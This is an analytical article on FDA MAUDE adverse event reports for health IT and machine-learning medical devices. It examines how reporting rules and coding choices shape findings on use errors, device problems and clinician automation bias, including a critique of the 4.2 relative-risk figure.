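# Use errors and clinician reliance in FDA adverse event reports on health IT and machine-learning devices

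## What is an FDA device report, and what would automation bias look like in one?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including pacemakers, infusion pumps and much software. When a device may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has failed in a way that could, its manufacturer must send the agency a medical device report. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE), after removing trade secrets and personal details.

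Researchers have read and coded MAUDE reports to learn how clinical software goes wrong in everyday use. Some studies cover health IT, meaning software and systems that store, show or process clinical information, such as ordering, records and imaging systems. Others cover ML devices, which are FDA-authorised devices that use machine learning for at least part of their task, such as marking suspicious spots on a scan.

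Software can give a wrong answer, and a clinician can then accept it. Psychologists call this automation bias when the clinician accepts the answer because they give automated output too much weight. Whether a MAUDE report can reveal automation bias depends heavily on who writes the report and what the rules require them to include.

### What a report contains and who sends it

A report combines coded fields with free text. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields, which cover the product, the date and place of the event, the patient's outcome, the operator of the device and whether the manufacturer evaluated it. Reporters also choose standard problem codes. The agency's public data service, openFDA, shows separate codes for a software problem and for incorrect settings. The free text includes a description of the event and a further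 narrative where the manufacturer can add its own evaluation. No listed field records what the user had concluded before seeing the device's output, or whether the output changed the user's mind. If a report includes that information at all, it will usually be in the free text.

The event type is normally death, injury or malfunction. Some records are marked "other", which does not match any event that must be reported under Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). Part 803 defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to otherwise perform as intended.

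Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" must report. User facilities are hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics for diagnosis or treatment.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that call for action against an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
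| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Certain malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Health professionals, patients, consumers | Whatever they choose | FDA | None |

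The reporting deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the event. For a manufacturer's 30-day report, that is when any employee becomes aware of it. A hospital has no duty to report a malfunction that injured nobody. A doctor's own office does not count as a user facility, so a small private practice does not have the reporting duties that a mammography centre has. Distributors only have to keep records. The rules cover software only if the law treats it as a device.

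Anyone else may report voluntarily. The FDA's *Human Factors* page directs consumers and health professionals to MedWatch, the agency's voluntary reporting programme, and lists use errors among the things they can report there. A radiologist who realised that a program's output had led her to make a mistake could report it and explain how it happened. However, more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to the trade publication Regulatory Focus.

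So the public generally learns what a clinician did through the company that made the device. In its guidance on Part 803, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the FDA expects the company to investigate and to include what it can learn by contacting the hospital. The agency asks for a good-faith effort but sets no minimum number of attempts. One question in the guidance concerns a hypothetical firm that calls hospitals and sometimes finds nobody willing to talk. A company in that position can still test its software, but it is much less likely to find out what the radiologist was thinking.

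The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page, but that figure looks low for recent years. In a study in *The BMJ*, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined manufacturers' initial reports from September 2019 to December 2022, which totaled about 4.4 million according to MedTech Dive. The study counted 13,587 deaths and 1,552,268 injuries (HealthDay, 2025), which leaves roughly 2.9 million malfunctions, about two thirds of the total. Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

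One report can also cover many events, because the FDA lets some companies file summaries. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a later *BMJ* study that found serious faults in these summaries. In 57% of them the event appeared "without identified device or use problem", so they can't help a reader tell one kind of problem from the other. 38% gave insufficient information about the device problem, and 11% were wrongly presented as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

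Even a complete set of reports would not show how often events occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported or how often people used each device. The FDA warns against using MAUDE to estimate how common an event is or to compare devices. Submitting a report is not an admission of fault, and the FDA says a report does not by itself establish that the device caused the event.

The FDA also plans to replace MAUDE with a single platform for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. It launched the platform in March 2026 and planned to make the switch that May. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* page later gave 27 July as the date for connecting electronic device reporting to the new platform. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), from the business news service The Capitol Forum, was still using MAUDE in mid-August. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note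 from the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the reporting duties are unchanged, so companies still have to disclose the same events.

### Must anyone report a user error that harmed nobody?

Under Part 803, a device "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury if it was, or may have been, a factor in it. The regulation lists user error among the ways this can happen, alongside failure, malfunction, inadequate design, manufacture and labelling. A company therefore cannot leave a death unreported on the grounds that the user made a mistake. According to FDA guidance, user error is included because it often reflects a problem with the labelling, the interface or some other part of the design.

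If the manufacturer decides that an event resulted solely from user error, with no other performance issue and no device-related death or serious injury, it does not have to report it to the FDA. It should keep the information in its complaint files, which are open to FDA inspectors but not to researchers.

The guidance is not binding, but the regulation supports the same conclusion. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury to which its device may have contributed, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. It therefore does not have to report a harmless mistake made with a device that worked to specification.

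In one example from the guidance, a surgical team sets up a device of the wrong size and has to fetch another while the patient waits, stable and unharmed. The manufacturer does not have to report this. If a broken suture had caused the same delay, the event might be reportable as a malfunction, even if the patient was unharmed. Similarly, under the guidance, if a user combines a device with another company's component despite a label warning against it, a resulting death or serious injury is reportable, but the incompatibility does not count as a malfunction.

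The reporting rule is much stricter for malfunctions. Manufacturers must presume that a malfunction will recur, and must report it if a recurrence would have more than a remote chance of causing death or serious injury, even if the first occurrence hurt nobody. They may therefore have to report a harmless bug but not a harmless misuse of the same program.

Harmless use errors can appear in MAUDE because a user may report one voluntarily and a cautious company may report more than it must. But the rules do not provide for collecting these errors systematically, so a small number of reports is poor evidence that the errors are rare.

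### Use error, defect, algorithm error, automation bias

In the FDA's guidance, "use error" and "user error" both mean a device-related mistake by the person using the device. More fully, a use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend and the user did not expect. For example, a user might choose the wrong setting.

A software defect, or bug, is a fault that makes a program behave differently from its specification. An algorithm error is a wrong output from an algorithm, whether or not the software contains a defect. A bug can cause an algorithm error, but a machine-learning model can also run exactly as designed and still be wrong about a particular patient. A model that meets a labeled accuracy of 90% still gets about 10% of cases wrong.

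When a defect or algorithm error produces a wrong output, automation bias explains why a person goes along with it. It takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose that a program recommends. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the automation did not flag it.

Automation bias can count as use error under the FDA's broad wording, since the clinician made a mistake involving the device. A company might easily conclude otherwise, because the clinician pressed no wrong button and an investigator who checks only how she operated the product may find nothing wrong. The case for calling it use error is stronger if the instructions told her to examine the whole image regardless of what the software marked, and she did not.

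### One missed tumour, several explanations

A hypothetical product marks suspected cancers on mammograms. It gives each region of the image a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marks any region that scores above 60. According to its label, it marks 90 of every 100 cancers. One patient's mammogram contains a small tumour, and the product marks nothing.

A faulty update may have made the program skip the only one of the four standard views that shows the tumour clearly, which would be a software defect. Or the program may have analysed every view as designed and scored the tumour at 52. That would be an algorithm error without a software defect, one of the ten misses in a hundred that the label allows for. Or a technician may have mistakenly left on an optional mode that raises the threshold to 80 to reduce false alarms. If the tumour scored 70, it would have been marked in the normal mode.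 That would be a use error, because the software worked correctly for the mode it was in.

In all three cases, the radiologist sees a mammogram with no marks. If she finds the tumour herself, the patient gets prompt treatment, but if she clears the patient, the cancer may become life-threatening before anyone finds it. Part 803 and the guidance apply to the manufacturer as follows.

| Why the tool marked nothing | Radiologist finds the tumour, no harm | Radiologist clears the patient, serious harm |
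|---|---|---|
| Bug | Reportable as a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to contribute to death or serious injury | Reportable |
| Error within the stated accuracy | Probably not reportable, since the device met its label's claims | Reportable if the tool may have been a factor |
| Wrong setting | Not reportable | Reportable |

The entries for the error within stated accuracy need some judgement. The FDA says that a device can contribute to an injury without malfunctioning, and complications that the label anticipates are not exempt from reporting. A manufacturer might reply that its tool only assists and that the radiologist made the decision. Part 803 excuses a company from reporting when a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute. But the threshold is only that the device "may have been a factor", so that conclusion would be hard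 to defend if the radiologist had looked at the tool's output before deciding.

None of this shows automation bias yet, even in the right-hand column. The radiologist might have noticed a faint density and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, or she might have skimmed the image because the tool had marked nothing. Both are omission errors. But she might also have searched the image as carefully as she always does and missed a tumour that was hard to see. In that case her error was independent of the tool's, and she would have made it with the tool switched off. Automation bias means that the output affected her judgement, so showing it requires some comparison with what she would have decided without the output.

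A small change to the product would also change how her error is classified. If the tool printed "no sign of cancer" and she cleared the patient because of that, she would have acted on a wrong output, which is a commission error, even if the tumour, the software fault and the harm were all the same.

A defect and automation bias can also occur together. Suppose the bug suppressed the mark, and the radiologist noticed the density but dismissed it because there was no mark. If the program had marked the density, she would probably have recalled the patient. If she had given the missing mark less weight, she would have recalled the patient despite the bug. The harm required both the defect and the bias, so finding one does not rule out the other. If the cause was a wrong setting instead of a bug, two people could have made errors, the technician who left the mode on and the radiologist who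 trusted the result.

The manufacturer's full report on the combined case might read: "The site stated that the software had not marked a lesion that later proved to be cancer. The company found that an update had left one view unanalysed. It has issued a correction." All of this could be accurate, and a researcher would be right to record a software defect. But the report would omit the density the radiologist saw and her reason for dismissing it. Without those details, nobody could distinguish her case from one in which the radiologist never saw the tumour.

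## What did the first studies of health IT reports find about human error?

The first researchers to search MAUDE for clinical software found few reports, and almost all of the problems in them looked technical. A team led by Farah Magrabi, a health informatics researcher in Australia, attributed 96% of the problems it found to machines and only 4% to the interface between people and computers. The 4% figure depends on who wrote the reports and what the team counted as a machine problem, so it doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians rarely make mistakes with software. When human-factors specialists later re-examined the same reports, they found human involvement in many more of them.

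### Finding the reports

The FDA did not design MAUDE to collect health IT events, so researchers have to search for them. Myers, Jones and Sittig (2011), in *Review of reported clinical information system adverse events*, searched three national databases of device reports for clinical information systems. They found 120 unique reports among more than 1.4 million, about products from 32 manufacturers. The reports described missing or incorrect data, data displayed for the wrong patient, unavailable systems and chaos during downtime. The researchers linked these events to the design, implementation, use and support of the systems, so use was one of four kinds of cause.

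Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012), in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety*, searched 899,768 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010 for keywords in the brand name, generic name and manufacturer fields. This gave 1,100 hits. They removed duplicates and unrelated reports, which left 678. These described 436 separate events, since a company may follow its first report of an event with a second that adds information.

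Health IT therefore made up about 0.1% of the reports searched. In *Exploring Health Information Technology Events from FDA MAUDE Database* (2018), Yao, Kang and colleagues searched reports from 2008 to 2016 with a longer list of keywords, had experts review a sample, and estimated the share at 0.69%. Almost 30% of the health IT reports in their sample carried the product code for patient monitors with arrhythmia detection or alarms, so the broader search brought in a good deal of bedside equipment. In a related study, *Toward safer health care* (2018), Kang, Wang, Yao and colleagues named hardware, software and user interface design as frequent contributing factors. Yao and colleagues did not estimate how many of the events involved human error. The 4% describes the events that one keyword list found in two and a half years of reports, and nobody knows whether it would hold for the larger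 set.

### How the classification worked

Magrabi's team started with a list of 32 types of problem that it had developed in an earlier study of Australian incident reports. The team read some of the FDA events repeatedly, looking for problems that the list did not cover, and added four categories: software functionality, system configuration, interfaces with devices and network configuration. All four were on the technical side of the classification, so the human side gained no new categories.

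Two coders then independently classified the remaining 436 events. They could assign an event to more than one category, and they identified 712 problems, or about 1.6 per event. They divided these mainly into machine-related problems and problems at the human–computer interface, a split that researchers adapted for ML devices in 2023. Only 4% of the problems were at the human–computer interface, so the study's findings on human error are based on roughly 28 coded problems.

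To check that the coders agreed, the team calculated kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters a great deal when one category is rare. Suppose two coders each label 96% of problems "machine" and 4% "human" at random, without reading the reports. They will still agree on about 92% of the problems (0.96² + 0.04²). If they read the reports and agree on 98%, kappa is only about 0.74. Even a perfect kappa would show only that both coders understood the reports in the same way, so if the company had misjudged the cause of a problem, both would record its mistake.

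The coders also used the free text to classify each event's outcome. The categories included harm to a patient, near misses that someone caught in time, disruptions to care, and hazards, meaning circumstances that could have led to harm. Hazards accounted for 46% of the events. Patients were harmed in 11% (46 events), and the team linked four deaths to health IT problems. The team had examined the 46 harmful events in a separate 2011 paper.

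The large share of hazards probably raises the proportion of machine problems in the reports, because the reporting rules cover some harmless malfunctions but not harmless user mistakes. This effect may have been weaker for health IT than for other devices, because the FDA was not enforcing its reporting rules for such software and companies mostly reported by choice. But nobody knows how the companies that chose to report differed from the rest.

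### A confusing menu and a wrong dose

In one of the FDA reports, users of a prescribing system had to scroll through a drop-down menu with too many options in a counter-intuitive order, and a patient received an excessive dose. Magrabi, Ong and Coiera discuss this as a problem of system design in *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT* (2016). That is sensible if the aim is to prevent another overdose, because fixing a menu is easier than making every prescriber more careful. But somebody presumably also picked the wrong item, which regulators call a use error.

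Another report concerned an electronic record that displayed weight in pounds when clinicians worked in kilograms. The chapter also describes this as a design problem, a mismatch between the system and the way its users think. A clinician who reads the pounds as kilograms will overestimate the patient's weight by a factor of 2.2, and any weight-based dose will be too large by the same factor. The design created this danger, but harm to the patient depended on whether the clinician noticed the unit and converted the weight.

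In a third, clearer case, an order-entry system did not let users discontinue or modify orders, which was likely to cause medication errors. Even an alert doctor who knew that an order should stop could not stop it in the system.

The chapter separately discusses how people use systems. In one example, a doctor takes a phone call, returns to the wrong record and writes a prescription for the wrong patient. In another, a clinician prescribes the wrong drug after wrongly assuming that the system would warn of any drug interaction. The second clinician trusted the software too much and made an omission error of the kind that automation bias produces. Magrabi, Ong and Coiera take their design examples from the FDA reports, but they do not cite the FDA study for either of these examples, and they take the second from other research.

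### Who was describing the problem

In an earlier Australian study, Magrabi's group sorted the same kind of problem and found that sociotechnical factors, which include training, workload and the way work is organised, played a part in 45% of the incidents. *Building Usability Knowledge for Health Information Technology* (2019), which Magrabi co-wrote, compares that figure with the 4% from the FDA reports, 10% from a study in Wales and about 17% from a study of medication errors at a single hospital.

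In the 2019 paper, the researchers say that manufacturers' reports were informative about how software and hardware failed, while health professionals' reports emphasised training and how well a system fitted into clinical work. In the 2012 study, Magrabi and colleagues called the FDA reports a useful new source of information on the nature of software problems, and they did not present the 4% as an error rate for clinicians. The 2016 chapter goes further, citing the 96% as evidence that technical failure is a major contributor to health IT incidents, although "technical failure" is a loose label for a category that seems to have included confusing menus. The chapter also warns that health IT events were very likely under-reported, since neither the American nor the Australian system was built to track them.

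By contrast, most reports about electronic health records from Pennsylvania hospitals involved mistakes in entering data, and few involved technical failure. Marella and fellow analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects such reports, published a study of 3,099 of them in 2012. They coded the reports with a published classification for health IT problems. They suggested that the pattern might reflect the mindset of the frontline staff who wrote the reports.

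That explanation is plausible, and it applies equally well to manufacturers. A nurse who types a weight into the wrong box can see what she did, but she cannot see a programming fault that attaches test results to the wrong patient when the system is busy. The company's engineers can inspect the program, but they will not learn that the nurse was covering two wards unless someone at the hospital tells them.

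Still, authorship can't explain the whole difference. The Pennsylvania reports were about electronic records, while the FDA reports included a lot of imaging software. The events also differed in severity, with patient harm in only 15 of the 3,099 Pennsylvania reports, compared with 46 of the 436 FDA events. Staff may well report many small slips that companies would never hear about. The share of problems attributed to human error can move from a small minority to a majority when the source of the reports changes, but the comparison doesn't show which source is more accurate, and both may be far from the truth.

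### The same reports, read for usability

The 2019 study avoids this difficulty because its human-factors specialists went back to the FDA reports that Magrabi's team had already classified. They began with 359 reports, covering 242 incidents, that the earlier work had identified as involving human factors. Those incidents make up more than half of the original 436 events. The 4% figure is much lower, most likely because it includes only problems with what the person did, while "human factors" also covers faults that make the product hard to use.

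The specialists separated each incident into three parts. A usability flaw is a feature of the system that makes users' tasks difficult, unpleasant or impossible. A usage problem is the effect of that flaw on the user, such as entering the wrong dose. A negative outcome is the resulting effect on the patient or on the delivery of care. The specialists accepted only factual descriptions and excluded guesses, whether their own or the reporter's. Their agreement on which reports to include was good, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.79 for the two batches they checked.

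| What the specialists counted | Incidents | Share of the 436 events |
|---|---|---|
| Already identified as involving human factors | 242 | 56% |
| Described a usability flaw | 229 | 53% |
| Described an effect on the user | 68 | 16% |
| Traced a flaw through the user to a patient safety problem | 36 | 8% |

A usability flaw belongs to the product, so 53% should not replace 4% as the share of health IT events that people cause. Some of the flaws look much like ordinary defects, such as the flipped images described in 17 reports. Many of the flaws also had no known effect on anyone. In 104 of the 229 incidents, the reporter stated that there had been no consequences, and in another 46 the reporter mentioned none.

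The count of 68 incidents that affected the user is a better guide to how often people appear in these reports, and it is more than twice the roughly 28 problems that the original coding classed as human. The 68 are not all mistakes, because the specialists also counted uncertainty and extra work as usage problems. They looked for usage problems only in the 242 incidents they started with, so the remaining events may include others.

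The closest evidence of reliance on software comes from the 36 incidents in which a flaw led to a patient safety problem. Of these, 31 involved systems for ordering drugs, keeping records or managing medication, and in 26 of the 31 the main flaw was in the information clinicians depended on. This information was wrong, ambiguous, missing, illegible or impossible to find, so clinicians missed what they needed or could not order or carry out treatment correctly. Some patients were harmed, and some died.

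A clinician who acts on a false medication list has relied on the software, but not necessarily too much. A nurse on a night shift may have no other source for what the patient is taking, and it would be odd to call her biased for believing the list. There would be more reason to call her biased if the patient had just told her that the drug had been stopped. Such circumstances can make a flaw more or less likely to reach the patient, but the 2019 study did not identify them. It warns that the same flaw might do more or less damage in other settings.

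The main kinds of usage problem were distrust of the system, errors, uncertainty, missed information, breaches of safety procedures and increased workload. Excessive trust is not on that list, although it could explain some of the errors. In two incidents, an ordering system neither blocked nor warned about multiple orders for drugs of the same class or at different doses. Clinicians "inadvertently" ordered duplicate or additional medication, which patients received. That word is consistent with two explanations. The clinicians may have been counting on the system to warn them, which would make these omission errors. Or they may not have known about the earlier orders and expected no warning, in which case the software failed to catch an oversight.

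## How did the main study of ML devices separate use problems from device problems?

In 2023 David Lyell, Ying Wang, Enrico Coiera and Farah Magrabi applied a classification that Magrabi's group had built for health IT to ML devices. They collected 266 events from MAUDE and divided them into device problems and use problems. Device problems made up 93% of the events. The other 7% were use problems, but these were 4.2 times as likely to involve patient harm. The trade publication HealthExec, in *‘Maude’ analysis uncovers problematic AI patterns* (2023), said this might be the first systematic analysis of its kind.

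The ratio of 4.2 is calculated correctly, and it changes little without the product that supplied most of the events. But manufacturers have to report harmful use problems and can keep most harmless ones in their own files. That difference alone could produce a ratio this large, even if use problems were no more dangerous than device problems.

### Finding the ML devices

MAUDE has no field that shows whether a device uses machine learning, so the team had to start from lists of products. It looked for catalogues of AI devices published before August 2021 and found seven journal articles and an online database from the American College of Radiology. Together these had 875 entries, covering 508 separate devices.

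The team then searched MAUDE for reports on each device from 1 January 2015 to 22 October 2021. Few reports include the device's FDA approval number, so they also searched by manufacturer and product name and kept incidents dated after the approval. For products sold to consumers, they searched the MAUDE website by hand, because members of the public may give only the company's name.

Most of the catalogues gave no method for checking that a product used machine learning, so the researchers read the FDA's approval documents and the manufacturer's marketing material for every device that appeared in a report. They kept a device only if one of these described AI, machine learning or a specific method such as neural networks. They accepted the companies' claims because the FDA prohibits misleading ones. They also dropped devices that only supply data to a separate ML program, most commonly blood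 glucose meters.

Checking whether each device used machine learning largely determined what the study covered. The automatic search returned at most 1,000 results per query. Five devices exceeded that limit, with more than 18,000 results between them, including 11,848 for one device. The team excluded all five because it could not confirm that any of them used machine learning. Reports from even one of them could have dominated the sample. No official list yet settles such cases. FDA identifies products for its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page mainly from AI-related terms in their public summaries, and says the list is not comprehensive.

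The search ended with 266 events involving 25 devices. In a follow-up paper, *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Wang, Lyell and colleagues put the total at 275, or about one in 20,000 reports in the database (0.005%). Even the narrow search for health IT in 2012 had found about one in 1,300.

Most ML devices seem to have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a later count of 691 cleared devices, found reports for only 36. The others may have worked well, been little used, or made errors that nobody recognised as something to report.

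Manufacturers sent 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other user facilities sent 11, and 14 were voluntary. The reporters labelled 238 of the events as malfunctions, 25 as injuries, one as a death and two as "other". So most of the accounts the researchers read came from companies describing faults in their own products.

### One category for each event

Two researchers separately classified every event as a device problem if it was mainly technical or a use problem if it mainly involved human factors. They then gave each event a single, more specific category, based on the root cause the reporter had identified or the most significant factor leading to the event. The two then agreed on a joint answer, with a third researcher settling disputes and a clinician available for medical questions.

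Coders in the 2012 study could assign an event to several categories, while those in the 2023 study could choose only one. Allowing only one makes the percentages easy to add up, but it hides combinations of problems. For example, a bug might suppress the mark on a tumour, and the radiologist might then dismiss what she saw. The 2012 coders could record both the bug and the radiologist's decision, but the 2023 coders would have to classify the event as a device problem if the manufacturer's report traced it to the bug.

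The team added three categories to the older classification:

- Contraindicated use, which means using a device for a purpose, or on a patient, that its instructions rule out.
- Errors in carrying out a task with the device, such as choosing the wrong setting.
- Algorithm errors.

Two of the three new categories concern people, whereas all the new categories in 2012 were technical. But none of the three describes a clinician who uses a device for its proper purpose, sets it up correctly and then accepts a wrong answer. The closest match is "algorithm error", which covers the machine's part in the event and counts as a device problem. Automation bias could therefore be present in the sample but be counted mostly as device problems.

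The researchers also classified the consequences of each event, recording the most serious outcome when there were several.

| Consequence | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard that could cause harm in other circumstances | 175 | 66% |
| Harm to a patient | 43 | 16% |
| No consequence | 24 | 9% |
| Near miss that someone caught | 11 | 4% |
| Disruption to care without harm | 8 | 3% |
| Complaint | 5 | 2% |

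Other writers have misreported several of these figures, partly because the study's own abstract swaps two of them, giving 9% for disrupted care and 3% for no consequence. A chart in the conference slides by Wang, Lyell and colleagues (2023), *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving ML-Enabled Medical Devices*, confirms the counts in the table. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) repeats the incorrect 9% for disrupted care.

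A more misleading error appears in AHRQ PSNet's *More than algorithms* (2023), a summary on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It calls the majority of the events near misses, so readers would conclude that clinicians usually catch the errors these devices make. The study found only 11 near misses. Most events were hazards, which can include a broken part that nobody had to catch.

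### What went wrong, and where

The team placed the problems along the path from the user through the device and back to the user. The right-hand columns below exclude the mammography machine that supplied 184 of the events. Their figures are based on the assumption that all 184 were failures of data capture, as the study's text implies, although one may have been a user's mistake.

| Stage | All events | Share of 266 | Without mammography | Share of 82 |
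|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data capture by the device | 218 | 82% | 34 | 41% |
| Processing inside the device | 28 | 11% | 28 | 34% |
| User's input to the device | 11 | 4% | 11 | 13% |
| Contraindicated use | 7 | 3% | 7 | 9% |
| Device's output | 1 | under 1% | 1 | 1% |

The event counts for the stages add up to 265, one short of the total. The missing event must be a device problem, because the 11 and the 7 account for all 18 use problems.

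In 203 of the 218 data-capture events, the device captured no data. Scanner arms moved on their own, parts broke or overheated, and machines froze or would not switch on. In the other 15, the device produced an image or a reading with errors. The 184 mammography events all involved one model of X-ray machine. It uses machine learning for part of its task, but a scanner arm can also jam or swing unexpectedly on a machine without machine learning. Only one event in the sample came from a product that the FDA classes as computer-assisted detection, software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist.

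In *When AI goes wrong* (2023), a podcast from the Royal Australasian College of Physicians, the host suggested to Lyell that one mammography device had inflated the data-capture category. It clearly had, since excluding that device lowers data capture from 82% of events to about 40% and raises use problems from 7% to more than 20%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in later reports. They trained text classifiers to find ML events and ran them on reports from November 2021 to March 2022. Three of the classifiers agreed on 29 events, all of them genuine, and 26 of these involved data capture by imaging systems. This is weak confirmation, because classifiers trained on the original sample would be best at finding similar events.

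Of the 28 problems inside the device, 25 were algorithm errors. The other three concerned how the software functioned, including a bug that misreported a patient's total daily insulin. The RACP host gave 28 as the number of algorithm errors, which merges the two groups. The 25 algorithm errors may not all be failures of machine learning. In one product for measuring blood flow to the heart, a machine-learning model extracts the shape of the arteries and a conventional physics model calculates the flow. The researchers could not tell from the reports which algorithm in such a chain had gone wrong.

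If none of the 25 algorithm errors came from the mammography machine, they make up 30% of the sample without that machine, compared with 9% of the full sample. Lyell and colleagues were right that safety problems involve more than algorithms, but their headline percentages make algorithms look less important than they would in a sample with fewer reports of faulty X-ray machines.

The use problems also varied. Most of the 11 user-input events were wrong settings, calibrations or positions. Six of the seven cases of contraindicated use involved consumers with a heart monitor, and the other involved a clinician. In its guidance for manufacturers, the FDA calls reports of user error especially important when people use a device outside healthcare facilities. That may be one reason home users are so prominent in such a small group.

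### Where the 4.2 comes from

To compare the two kinds of problem, the team counted how many events of each kind had harmed a patient.

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problems | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

The relative risk is the first share divided by the second:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (33 ÷ 248) = 0.556 ÷ 0.133 ≈ 4.2

With only 18 use problems, chance could have moved this figure a good deal. The usual approximation starts from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

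√(1/10 − 1/18 + 1/33 − 1/248) ≈ 0.266

Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.68. Dividing and multiplying 4.2 by that factor gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7, which matches the published one. A separate significance test found that if harm were equally common in both groups, the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance would be below 0.001.

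Both calculations assume the events were independent, but they were not. Most came from a single model of machine, and one consumer heart monitor accounted for a third of the use problems, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. The interval also doesn't account for how events got into the database or how the coders labelled them.

The study records harm only as present or absent, which affects the ratio. Of the 43 harms, 23 were extra exposure to X-rays, usually because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. At least 15 of the 43 came from reports filed as malfunctions rather than injuries. If all 23 extra exposures were device problems, as the descriptions suggest, excluding them would cut the number of device problems with harm from 33 to 10 and raise the ratio to 13.8. Counting near misses or hazards as partial harms would lower it. Judging how dangerous use problems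 are therefore requires deciding whether a repeated mammogram is the same kind of outcome as a radiation overdose.

Lyell and colleagues described the result as consistent with earlier research on health IT. One such study, on which Magrabi also worked, analysed events from England's national programme for health IT and found harm in 25% of cases involving human factors and 8% of technical ones. It reported that human problems were "four times as likely" to cause harm, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares harmful events with harmless ones rather than with all events. The simple ratio of 25% to 8% is about 3.1. The odds ratio for the ML study would be (10 ÷ 8) ÷ (33 ÷ 215), or about 8.1. Both studies found that human problems were more likely to involve harm, but their figures of 4 and 4.2 look similar only because they are different measures.

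### Leaving out the mammography machine

One product accounted for 184 of the 266 events, which could easily distort a comparison, but the study's list of harms allows readers to exclude that product. Mammography accounts for 26 of the 43 harms. Nineteen of those 26 were extra X-ray exposures. Moving machinery struck the patient in three cases and moved during a biopsy in two. The other two were an electric shock and a set of misplaced biopsy markers.

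The calculation depends on whether the misplaced markers were a device problem or a use problem. It also assumes that every other mammography event was a device problem.

| Misplaced markers classed as | Use problems with harm | Device problems with harm | Relative risk | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 10 of 18 (56%) | 7 of 64 (11%) | 5.1 | 2.3 to 11.4 |
| Use problem | 9 of 17 (53%) | 8 of 65 (12%) | 4.3 | 2.0 to 9.5 |

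The first row subtracts all 184 events and all 26 harms from the device column. The second subtracts one harmful event from the use column and the other 183 events and 25 harms from the device column.

The lower figure seems more likely. Macquarie University, the researchers' own institution, reported in its summary, *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, that someone had entered data incorrectly and the patient needed surgery to remove the markers. That sounds like a use problem. The study also lists nine other harms described as caused by something a person did, so counting this one would give ten, the total in the study's table. However, the study's text appears to put all 184 mammography events under data capture, which favours the higher figure.

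The other assumption could also be wrong. In one biopsy event, the machine lost its target and a clinician then moved the needle by hand. If the coders treated both that event and the misplaced markers as use problems, the ratio would be about 3.7. If some harmless mammography events were use problems, it would be higher than the table shows.

Mammography device problems involved harm about as often as the rest, in 14% of cases compared with 11% or 12%, so removing them takes away many events but changes the harm rate little. The mammography reports therefore distort the study's account of what goes wrong far more than they distort the 4.2 figure.

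### How selective reporting could produce the same ratio

The bigger difficulty is the events that never became reports, because the reporting rules cover many harmless malfunctions but not harmless use errors.

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 device problems and 1,000 use problems, 5% of each harm a patient. Manufacturers in this example report every device problem and every harmful use problem, but only a tenth of the harmless use problems.

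| | Device problems | Use problems |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events, all reported | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless events | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless events reported | 950 | 95 |
| Total reports | 1,000 | 145 |
| Share of reports with harm | 5% | 34.5% |

If use problems and device problems were equally common and equally dangerous but were reported selectively, a researcher who read all 1,145 reports correctly could still find a relative risk of harm of 6.9 for use problems. The researcher would also find that use problems made up only 13% of the events instead of half. In this example, selective reporting makes use problems look both rarer and more harmful than they are, and the study shows the same pattern.

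The 5% and the tenth are invented, and other values would change the ratio. If manufacturers also reported only half of the harmless device problems, the ratio would drop to 3.6. Harmful use problems might go unreported too, since a hospital may not want to admit that its staff made a mistake. If only half of them reached the database, with everything else as in the table, 25 of 120 use reports would involve harm and the ratio would be 4.2. The match with the study's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that ordinary assumptions can produce that figure even if use problems and device problems are equally dangerous.

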